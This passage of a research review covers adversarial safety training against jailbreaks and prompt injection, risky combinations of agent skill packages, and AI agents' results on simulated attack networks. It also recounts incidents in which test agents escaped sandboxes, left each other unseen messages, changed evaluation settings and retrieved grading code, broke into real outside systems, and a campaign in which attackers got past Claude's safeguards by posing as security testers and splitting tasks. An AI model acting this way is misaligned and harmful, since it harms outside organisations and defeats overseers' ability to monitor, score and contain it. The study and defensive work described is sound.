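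The old training gave almost no protection, while the new training protected against nearly the whole family of attacks. It is less clear whether the skill was new. Forged authority is a common trick, and familiar entries in a dictionary of skills might well have been enough to reconstruct much of this attack. But even if an attack's description resembles known skills, a model trained on those skills may not recognise the attack.

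Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks withheld from its training. In one test, they trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. In others, they withheld whole datasets or all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red made new attacks on the finished model and could try them out first, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-Red had also supplied the training examples, so this result is weaker evidence that the model resists attackers with different methods.

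### Two models that train against each other

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacking model and defending models improve against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical guarantee to this kind of training. A single model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, and the paper proves that at equilibrium the defender's answers to any prompt are safe on average, as judged by a reward model.

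In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and the defender, which take turns. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers after reading the result. *MAGIC* aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender has the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. A crossword chatbot that handles poems perfectly but would fail against a cipher does not meet this condition, even if no reader ever tries a cipher.

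A reply is safe if it earns the defender a reward of zero or more. If every prompt has a safe reply, such as a refusal or other fallback, then a defender at equilibrium gives only safe replies. The proof is that the best reply to any prompt earns at least zero, and a defender at equilibrium gives only best replies, because mixing in a worse one would lower its average reward.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. A reply counts as safe if the judge, a language model, approves it, so a disguise that the judge misses counts as a success for the defender. The fallback, refusing, also has to earn enough reward. Under Wen and colleagues' training rewards, refusing a harmless request earns the bonus for a safe reply minus the penalty for a wrongful refusal. If the penalty were larger than the bonus, a refusal would no longer guarantee the required reward.

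The theorem also does not limit the defender's effort. A defender who can play the best reply to every prompt is like a defender in Wu and colleagues' game who has enough effort to cover every combination for every intent. The attacker's success is also zero in that case. The guarantee therefore does not show how much training the defender needs as the number of combinations grows.

### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

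Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and Wen and colleagues say that computing one is generally intractable for language models. MAGIC approximates an equilibrium by freezing one model while training the other, then swapping their roles.

In the crossword game with two filters, the equilibrium is a mix of the two, but the newspaper and its readers would never reach it by taking turns to switch entirely to their best response. The newspaper would install the filter against poems, so readers would switch to metaphors. The newspaper would then switch to the metaphor filter, readers would go back to poems, and the cycle would repeat.

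Models learn in small steps instead, but the problem remains. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* that such training can cycle or settle at a point that isn't the game's solution. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022) noted in *STay-ON-the-Ridge* that no known method based on gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, was guaranteed to reach even a local equilibrium in games of this general kind. They proposed a different method that is guaranteed to reach one if the payoffs vary smoothly.

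The board game Go shows how large the gap can be. Idealised self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo, a program trained by self-play, beats human professionals, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacking programs that beat KataGo while losing to most amateurs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, beat it in 81% of games, though it did worse when the defender searched more before each move.

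Three of the attackers in those nine rounds did rather poorly against the defenders they were trained to beat. The last attacker beat all the defenders, so the earlier results were not evidence of robustness, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. This matters for MAGIC, where the attacker also became harder and harder to improve. Wen and colleagues describe the game as gradually stabilising and reaching an equilibrium, but a stuck attacker would produce the same pattern. They note that their attacker's search depends heavily on its initial training and on the capacity of the underlying model.

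### Results on attacks from outside the game

Tests with other attackers are better evidence than a stable training run. Wen and colleagues gave their attacker a start with 20 ways of rewriting requests, trained both models on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests, and then ran five established automated attacks against the defender. These are the success rates on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024:

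| Attack | Original model | After Liu and colleagues' training | After MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC protects against all five attacks, so its training carries over to unseen methods. The average success rate falls from 55% to 30%. But an attacker who is free to choose would use AutoDAN-Turbo, and that attacker's success rate falls only from 75% to 55%. On WildGuardTest, a fixed collection of disguised requests, the success rate falls from 36.5% to 2.3%. In general, attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than results on fixed test sets suggest.

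Conversations with several turns were harder still to defend. An automated attacker that tried ten strategies for each harmful request succeeded with at least one for 94.9% of requests on the original model and 85.4% after MAGIC. The success rate of a single strategy fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. If the strategies had succeeded independently, even a 43.0% success rate would have let the attacker succeed on nearly every request, so the trained model must resist some requests consistently.

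The effect on ordinary tasks varied with the model. Qwen2.5-7B kept its scores on general knowledge and on following instructions, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions dropped from 34% to 31%. The 14-billion-parameter version lost more. It answered 89% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 94%, and judges preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 31% of the time, down from 38%.

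Training with the game left the model refusing far fewer harmless disguised requests than simpler training did. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the 7B model on plain requests, with no attacker. On a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate was 12.7% for this version and 19.8% after MAGIC. But this version answered only 49.6% of harmless requests in similar disguises, compared with 96.8% after MAGIC. It had apparently learned to refuse disguised requests whether or not they were harmful.

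So a defender can get a large *G* simply by refusing anything that looks odd. The game improved the defender's ability to tell harmful disguised requests from harmless ones. A useful measurement of *G* would therefore have to hold the rate of wrongful refusals fixed.

### Training agents against injections that adapt

An AI agent that refuses to read its email is safe from hostile instructions in it, but can't do tasks that depend on email. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a defending agent for finishing its task safely. The defender's reward is 1 if it does both, −0.2 if it stays safe but fails the task, and −1 if the attacker takes control, even if the defender also finishes the task. The attacker's reward is 1 for success and close to 0 otherwise. The attacker can plant several injections during one task and revise each based on what the agent has just done.

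The payoffs don't add up to a constant, because a failed attack is worth the same to the attacker whether or not the agent finishes its task. The game is therefore general-sum, and the minimax result for zero-sum games doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues have each side maximise its average reward against a mixture of current and past opponents, without relying on a guarantee at equilibrium. Keeping past opponents in the mixture discourages the kind of circling seen in the two-filter game, since a newspaper that still faces some of last week's poems does worse if it forgets them.

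After this co-evolution comes a stage of imitation. The trained attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the defender learns to copy 5,760 runs in which these teachers finished the task safely. The results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three test runs, were:

| Training | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks finished safely under adaptive attack |
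|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attacks only | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-evolution | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Co-evolution and imitation | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training on fixed attacks cut the success of fixed attacks by 62% but of adaptive attacks by only 25%. This crude measure of transfer suggests that less than half of the protection carried over to adaptive attacks. Co-evolution did somewhat better, but most of the improvement came with imitation.

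Part of the robustness therefore comes from the teachers, which the same adaptive attacks defeated in only 0.4% and 5.1% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also tested how much imitation and co-evolution each contribute. Imitation alone reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to 15.0% when the teachers faced fixed attacks, and to 6.0% when they faced the co-evolved attackers. When the defender first co-evolved and then imitated teachers under fixed attacks, the rate was 9.0%. With the full method, it was 0.25%. Co-evolution clearly helps, both as a starting point for the defender and as a source of attacks. However, a company training its strongest model could not get the same benefit from imitation, because it has no stronger model to copy.

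The near-zero figure also depends on the attacker. In the AgentLAB test, GPT-5.4 wrote the injections, pursued types of goal left out of the training, and could revise each failed attack once. It succeeded in 37.4% of cases against the original model, 15.8% after co-evolution and 14.1% after imitation. The imitation stage made little difference in this test, although it had almost eliminated successes by Zhang and colleagues' own attacker.

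They also kept training one of their attackers against the finished defender, and the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%. This is a better check than replaying old attacks, but the attacker started from a late point in the co-evolution and shared the defender's base model. In Go, the attacker that broke the final defender had started from a much earlier version, so its play hadn't been shaped by those nine rounds. Attackers also did better with repeated attempts. When four of the stored attackers made two attempts each, at least one succeeded in 5.0% of cases.

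On tasks without any attack, the full method raised the completion rate slightly, from 77.9% to 80.5%. In a separate run, the effect varied by type of task. The trained agent finished 12 of 20 shopping tasks, up from 7, but 11 of 16 banking tasks, down from 15.

Zhang and colleagues also gave these tasks to a model trained with MAGIC. Adaptive injections succeeded against it in 18.6% of cases, but it finished only 25.5% of tasks when there was no attack. It was built to refuse harmful requests in conversation, and its older base model may explain much of the poor result. Adaptive injections succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Lifelong Defender, another model trained against jailbreaks, but it finished fewer than 8% of tasks when there was no attack.

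## Measurements of skill packages for AI agents

Training affects what an agent is willing to do, but its abilities depend on its tools, which many users now add by installing skill packages. Several 2026 studies measure how often packages that look safe individually would allow a dangerous action when combined, and whether models then take that action.

### Packages, registries and pooled capabilities

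A skill package is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. Skill packages are unrelated to attack skills such as metaphor. The agent keeps each package's name and description in its context and loads the full instructions when a task needs them. Users find packages on code-sharing sites or in public catalogues called registries, such as ClawHub.

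Suppose the crossword newspaper gives its office assistant one package for searching the puzzle archive and another for posting to a chat service. Both work in the same session, so the assistant can do everything either package allows and carry text from one to the other. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) points out that a package's list of the tools it needs doesn't confine it, because the whole agent's permission settings determine what it may do. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Claude Code can isolate files and network access, but users have to switch this on. Without isolation or permission prompts, a package runs with all of the user's privileges.

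Registries mostly scan packages one at a time, and the scanners disagree widely. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) ran two scanners on about 85,000 packages. One found at least a low-level problem in 91.4% of packages, and the other in 55.2%. The stricter one advised against installing up to 45.8% of them. These figures don't measure leaks that need two packages.

### How often tools depend on each other

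Spera proved that sets of capabilities that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but the proof doesn't show how common this is. As a first step towards measuring that, joint requirements were found in 42.6% of 900 records of tool use. The rate was 47.4% in 500 records from the ToolBench benchmark and 36.5% in 400 from TaskBench. A joint requirement can be harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary, so these rates are weak evidence of how often combined capabilities are dangerous.

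The labels are also uncertain. TaskBench comes with a graph of which tools depend on which, but a program inferred the requirements for ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand and largely agreed, but their agreement doesn't show how often the program was right. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks with independent labels, but those results were still pending in the March 2026 paper. The records also come from tasks built to involve several tools, so joint requirements may be less common in everyday use.

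### Risky pairs in one registry

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous pairs directly. They tried to download all 5,128 packages their program found on ClawHub and obtained 1,520. A second program searched each package's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. They then listed ten forbidden patterns of two or three capabilities each, such as reading files together with sending data, which counts as possible data theft.

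Of the 1,520 packages, 869 matched a forbidden pattern on their own. The other 651 were safe by this standard, and they make 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. When the program pooled the capabilities of each pair, 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%, matched at least one pattern. Almost three quarters of these matching pairs combined reading files with sending data.

The search for capabilities is crude because it matches words in the documentation as well as code, so even a note that a package needs no passwords can count as access to passwords. On a sample of 50 packages, its labels for file reading agreed with a language model's hardly more often than chance. Wang and colleagues therefore treat 22.25% as a ceiling, but it is a ceiling only for the 651 packages. Any package wrongly labeled as both reading files and sending data was excluded before the pairing, so the figure omits any real risks that package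 would have created with others.

To estimate how many matches were real, the researchers sampled 200, 20 for each pattern. Two language models judged each match, and one person read both judgments and decided. A match counted as real if both packages actually had the capabilities and the harm was plausible. The share of real matches ranged from 5% to 45% depending on the pattern. The average, weighted by how common each pattern is, was 18.2% (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

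Much of that figure depends on very few cases. Data theft makes up 43% of all matches, but only 2 of its 20 sampled matches were real. One more real match in that sample would have raised the overall share by two percentage points. The human auditor also saw the models' verdicts first and never overturned them in the 159 of 200 cases where the models agreed. Wang and colleagues say that a second auditor, working blind, would be needed to rule out bias.

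### From matches to pairs

The 18.2% applies to matches between a pair and a pattern, and one pair can match several patterns. A package that reads files and passwords, paired with one that sends data, matches three. The 47,075 flagged pairs have 78,878 matches between them, or about 1.68 each. If 18.2% are real, there are about 14,400 real matches, and

$$\text{risky pairs}=\frac{\text{real matches}}{\text{average number of real matches per risky pair}}$$

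Wang and colleagues multiply 22.25% by 18.2% and get 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,600. This is equivalent to dividing the 14,400 real matches by 1.68, the average number of matches per flagged pair. They assume that a pair's matches are either all real or all false, but the calculation also requires risky pairs to have as many matches on average as the other flagged pairs. If risky pairs had three matches each, there would be only about 4,800 of them, or 2.3% of all pairs. If they had one each, the rate would be 6.8%, the highest that 14,400 real matches allow. The paper acknowledges that real risks may cluster in pairs with several matches, which would push the rate below 4.05%. Given the confidence interval for the share of real matches, the upper limit of 6.8% could be anywhere between 4.2% and 10.2%.

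Even a small rate of risky pairs matters for an agent with many packages. Ten packages drawn at random from the 651 make 45 pairs, of which about ten would be flagged and about two would be risky at the 4.05% rate. But people don't choose packages at random, and the study has no data on which ones they install together.

### Whether models act on the opportunity

In a second stage, Wang and colleagues tested whether models would carry out a dangerous combination. They chose 13 pairs of packages that together let an agent download and run a program. All 13 pairs included the same popular note-taking package. When a user directly asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to download and run a program, it attempted to do so in all 39 trials, though in three it only issued the download.

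A stricter rerun gave three Claude models the same request with three of the pairs, for nine trials per model. Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole sequence every time. Opus 4.7 issued the download in eight trials but never ran the program, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other companies received the request without any tools, so they could only agree or decline. Three agreed in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-max agreed fully in one. The differences must come from the models, because the packages and the request were held constant and the differences are too large to be chance.

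A model's rank also depends on how the researchers present the test. In an earlier round that used abstract descriptions of capabilities instead of real packages, Sonnet 4.6 made 10 forbidden attempts in 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 made 4. No model made any in the 27 trials where the request came from injected text rather than the user.

The most informative test kept the request fixed and changed only the packages. The six models from other companies each had three runs per condition:

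| Packages installed | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The note-taking package only | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner only | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |

With so few runs, the drop from 17 to 11 could be partly chance. But these runs give no evidence that the dangerous pair made models more willing to comply.

Installing the pair didn't get the models to do anything they would otherwise have refused, which weakens one version of the claim that combining packages causes the harm. Another version, that the combination makes the harm possible, remains untested. It can't be tested on models without tools, and the trials with Claude don't test it either, because the agent had a command line from the start and could use it to download and run programs without any package. A proper test would need an agent that lacks the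 dangerous ability until it has both packages. For coding agents that already have a command line, the packages' combined capabilities may matter less than the accounts and passwords that come with them.

### Capabilities, trust and advice that pass between packages

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, studied three ways in which one package's output can lead to harm through another. They ran every trial in a mock environment and counted it only if the harmful change actually happened there. The table gives averages over the models tested.

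| What passes between packages | Design | Comparison condition | With the first package's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target | One package finds something, another acts on it; 150 pairs, nine models | 1.4% or less with one package | 33.6% |
| Trust | A review package vouches for a harmful package; 401 trials on each of five models | 1.1% without the endorsement | 83.9% |
| Advice | A package's assessment comes before a risky approval; 118 cases, ten models | 15.7% with unrelated context | 34.0% |

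The first comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a trial succeeds only if one package finds a target and the other acts on it. With either package missing, success is almost impossible by definition. The 33.6% figure is still informative, because the instructions described an ordinary task and didn't tell the agent to link the two packages. It combines results that differ widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful sequence in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

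The trust result is much better controlled, because the request to install the harmful package is the same with and without the endorsement. With the endorsement, four of the five models installed it at least 96% of the time, up from almost never, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 25%. However, one of the two packages is harmful on its own and the other wrongly endorses it, so a scanner that examined the harmful package properly could stop the attack without considering the pair.

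Advice had the weakest effect, and much of that effect did not come from combining packages. An ordinary description of a related task, with no package involved, raised risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. A package's assessment that sounded like permission, without granting it, raised them to 34.0%. Xie and colleagues also tested plain factual findings from a package, in the 52 cases that met a stricter standard for this condition. In those cases, the approval rate was 14.6% with unrelated context, 18.4% with plain findings, 35.1% with the related task description and 39.6% with the assessment that sounded like permission. So the wording of the context mattered more than whether it came from another package.

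### Harmless packages chosen to cause harm

An attacker would choose packages deliberately. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from eight harmful outcomes, such as stealing passwords or damaging files, and searched 4,000 public packages for pairs that together had the necessary capabilities. They selected 70 pairs for each outcome, 560 in all. About 98% of the packages passed each of three scanners.

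When the prompt helped the agent connect the two packages, unmodified pairs produced the harmful outcome in 27.9% of trials on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The rates rose to 73.8% and 32.1% when the researchers rewrote the instructions of both packages, and between 92% and 97% of the packages still passed the scanners.

In another test, which used plain, harmless tasks, the selected pairs caused the harm in 17.0% of trials and random pairs in 3.1%. After rewriting, the rates were 52.3% and 4.5%. The rate for random pairs presumably stayed low because rewriting can't supply a capability that neither package has. This is better evidence that the combination matters than anything in the registry study. It also fits that study's control. When a user asks outright for something harmful, the outcome depends on the model's willingness to comply, but when the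 task is harmless, the packages present make a real difference. But Zhou and colleagues report no runs without packages, and their attacker both chooses the packages and writes the task, though an outsider can rarely do either.

All these studies count opportunities for attack, not attacks that occurred. Wang and colleagues paired packages that perhaps nobody has installed together, and the other two teams staged every case themselves. Real attackers may not need pairs, since one campaign cited by Gandhi and colleagues placed 1,184 individually malicious packages on ClawHub.

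### Checking the whole installed set

The defence that needs the least computation pools the capabilities of all installed packages and compares the result with a list of forbidden patterns, which serve as the minimal unsafe sets described earlier. The version that Wang and colleagues propose takes less than a millisecond per installation. Every new package doubles the number of possible sets of packages, but the check doesn't have to list them, because one pass through ten patterns covers any number of packages.

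The check is this fast because it sorts everything that packages do into eight broad capabilities, which is also why about four in five matches are false. It misses any danger outside the ten patterns and any capability that the search overlooked. It decides whether to allow, warn or block based only on patterns that the new package completes for the first time. If the newspaper's assistant can already read files and send data, a second messaging package triggers no new warning about that pattern, though a more detailed mode lists each risky pair that the new package forms. Neither mode counts the agent's own tools. If they did, a command line would complete most of the patterns before the user installed anything.

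Gandhi and colleagues built a slower scanner that traces how packages could pass data, targets or decisions to each other. Fixed rules find some of the links, a language model proposes others, and a further model call checks each suspected problem against the source files. They tested it on 1,325 sets of packages, about half of them risky, adapted mainly from the benchmark of Xie and colleagues:

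| Method | Risky sets found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full scanner | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| A language model reading the whole set | 98.4% | 64.5% |
| An existing scanner that searches for suspicious text | 82.5% | 88.6% |

In a separate test without the language model, the rules found almost all the cases in which a target passes between packages and raised no false alarms. They found none of the cases in which advice is treated as permission, because those depend on what the text means. Some of the scanner's rules closely resemble the mechanisms in the benchmark, so the scanner may do worse on other kinds of danger. Its precision would also be lower in ordinary use. If only 4% of sets were risky and the error rates stayed the same, about 75% of alarms would be correct.

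On 1,587 real packages from popular code repositories, the scanner led to only two confirmed weaknesses that needed two packages. Those packages form about 1.26 million pairs, of which about 51,000 would be risky at the ClawHub audit's rate of 4.05%. However, the two studies examined different collections, and nobody knows how many real weaknesses the scanner missed. The audit also counted plausible risks, while Gandhi and colleagues required evidence of a route between the packages and of a result that the user hadn't authorised. A registry that warned about every plausible risk would therefore send users a very large number of warnings for each confirmed weakness.

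Gandhi and colleagues tested the two weaknesses in a sandbox by planting hostile text where the agent would read it during a legitimate task. GPT-5.2-Codex carried out the attack in 2 of 12 runs for one weakness and 5 of 12 for the other, while GLM-5 did so in 7 and 6 of 12, respectively. So an outsider can sometimes exploit a pair of harmless packages even when the user asks for nothing harmful.

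Running the scanner takes a moderate amount of time and computation. The median time per package was 0.04 seconds for the fixed rules and 5.3 seconds for the language model's review. Reviewing and validating the whole collection used about 10 million tokens. The scanner can't inspect code that a package downloads later, and the researchers haven't tested it against packages designed to fool it. Checking the installed set also requires knowing what is in it. *Skills Are Not Islands*, which analysed 1.43 million packages, found that packages often bring in other packages and services, so checking only the package the user selected isn't enough.

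Sets of skill packages that are deliberately hostile are harder to catch than sets that are harmful by accident. *ColluSkill* (2026) spread attacks across several packages and tested a check before installation. When the check had access to the packages already installed, the attack success rate fell from 69.0% to 22.5%, while the share of harmless workflows that passed fell only from 99.7% to 99.5%.

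### Isolating capabilities

Isolation limits what packages can do while they run, so it can help even when a scanner misses something. *SkillGuard* (2026) gives each package a list of permissions, much like a phone app's, and enforces it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox that blocks anything beyond a package's declared capabilities. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that such a sandbox no longer protects fully if a package can reach an unrestricted command line or an unfiltered channel.

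Confining each package separately doesn't stop a leak in which one package reads the files and another sends them, because both stay within their limits. The restriction has to apply to the transfer between them. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm when data from a file-reading package is about to reach an unrelated package with network access. This would work even for pairs that aren't on any list of patterns, but it interrupts legitimate work, and users may approve requests without reading them.

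Narrower restrictions can interrupt the user less often. To address one of their two real weaknesses, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the messaging package with one that has its own approval setting, so the user has to approve each message but not every other command. They had confirmed 55 weaknesses in all, 53 of them within single packages. For 47 of the 55, changes of this kind or rewritten instructions and code stopped the test attack in all three attempts and left the package's normal task working. Six were only partly fixed, and network restrictions in the sandbox prevented tests of the last two. A rewritten instruction that only tells the agent to ask first counts as a partial fix, because hostile text can persuade the agent to ignore it.

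## Multi-step attacks by AI agents in tests and in the field

Studies of skill packages count opportunities for attack, while tests on simulated networks and reports of real break-ins show AI agents carrying out attacks from start to finish. These tests and reports can therefore be used to check the models' assumptions about how attackers behave. The tests have known conditions but no human defenders. Public accounts of real break-ins leave out many details and cover only attacks that somebody noticed.

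### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In a May retest, a newer version of Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial systems (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

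AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for Zero Energy, the hardest network so far. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Network | Model | Results published | Runs completed successfully | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
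| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In the April test, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. If every step were equally hard and failures were independent, a 30% completion rate would mean passing each step about 96% of the time. The seven failed attempts would have stalled after about 12 steps on average, but they got through about 18, so the difficult steps were mostly late in the chain. The rise from three completed attempts to six requires only a small improvement per step, from about 96% to 98%, and with ten attempts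 per version, it could also be luck.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models received a goal, administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, combined what they learned on different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

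Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. The median cost fell by 61% from one model to the next. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If an attacker's search costs fell by 61% and nothing else changed, the deterrence condition of Majumdar and Chavan would require the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates to be about 2.6 times as high.

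### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to incidents. In terms of the earlier chain formula, detection rarely ended a campaign, so the models could keep retrying.

The time an attack takes becomes important once somebody responds to alarms. Suppose the first step raises an alarm, and the defenders are equally likely to shut the intruder out in any hour until they do. The attacker's chance of finishing first is then:

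| Length of attack | Defenders take 24 hours on average | Defenders take 4 hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 17% | Almost 0% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 53% | 2% |
| 5.3 hours (fastest run) | 80% | 27% |

The response times are invented, but they show how a faster model could defeat a defence that worked against its predecessor. The example also holds only if the intruder reveals itself at the start.

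Other conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. A setup mistake let the models skip part of the attack chain by reaching protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. Zorz notes that the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, unlike most companies' networks. Old systems would probably help an attacker, and AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

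AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect public use. Attackers using open-weight models face fewer such safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, open models would match it between January and April 2027. But AISI warned that its comparison didn't show whether open models would reproduce the more recent jumps in ability.

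In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, with less one-sided results. It succeeded on 63% of easy, 30% of medium and 39% of hard challenges, and on none in the highest tier. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates on the first three tiers were 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI model. On separate scenarios that required a whole attack, including recovery from failed steps, average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

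OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy supports the rating fairly directly, though for one small network and with the shortcuts described above.

### Break-ins by models under test

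In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). The independent evaluator METR investigated the agents' behaviour in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

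Most of the attack models treat each attempt as separate, but these agents could use one another's discoveries, so a step that one had solved no longer delayed the others. OpenAI's account of a related episode on 19 July, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), describes five agents that built on the work of others. They ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out*, agents had left each other messages for months without anyone noticing.

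Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

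AISI reported a similar incident in its own testing, in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install). ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* notes that AISI hadn't restricted the agents' access to the open internet. In its incident report, AISI credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage.

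Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the cases at the four companies, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents are good evidence of what agents can do when isolation fails, but weaker evidence of how attackers make decisions, because no human attacker had picked the victims or judged whether the attacks were worthwhile.

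### Attacks directed by people

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

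The attackers got past Claude's safeguards with two familiar skills, presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless separately. This incident resembles the games of Wu and colleagues more closely than the others do, because the attackers combined disguises to hide their intent. They used mostly standard tools against their victims. Claude made mistakes that held the attackers back, such as inventing credentials and claiming they worked.

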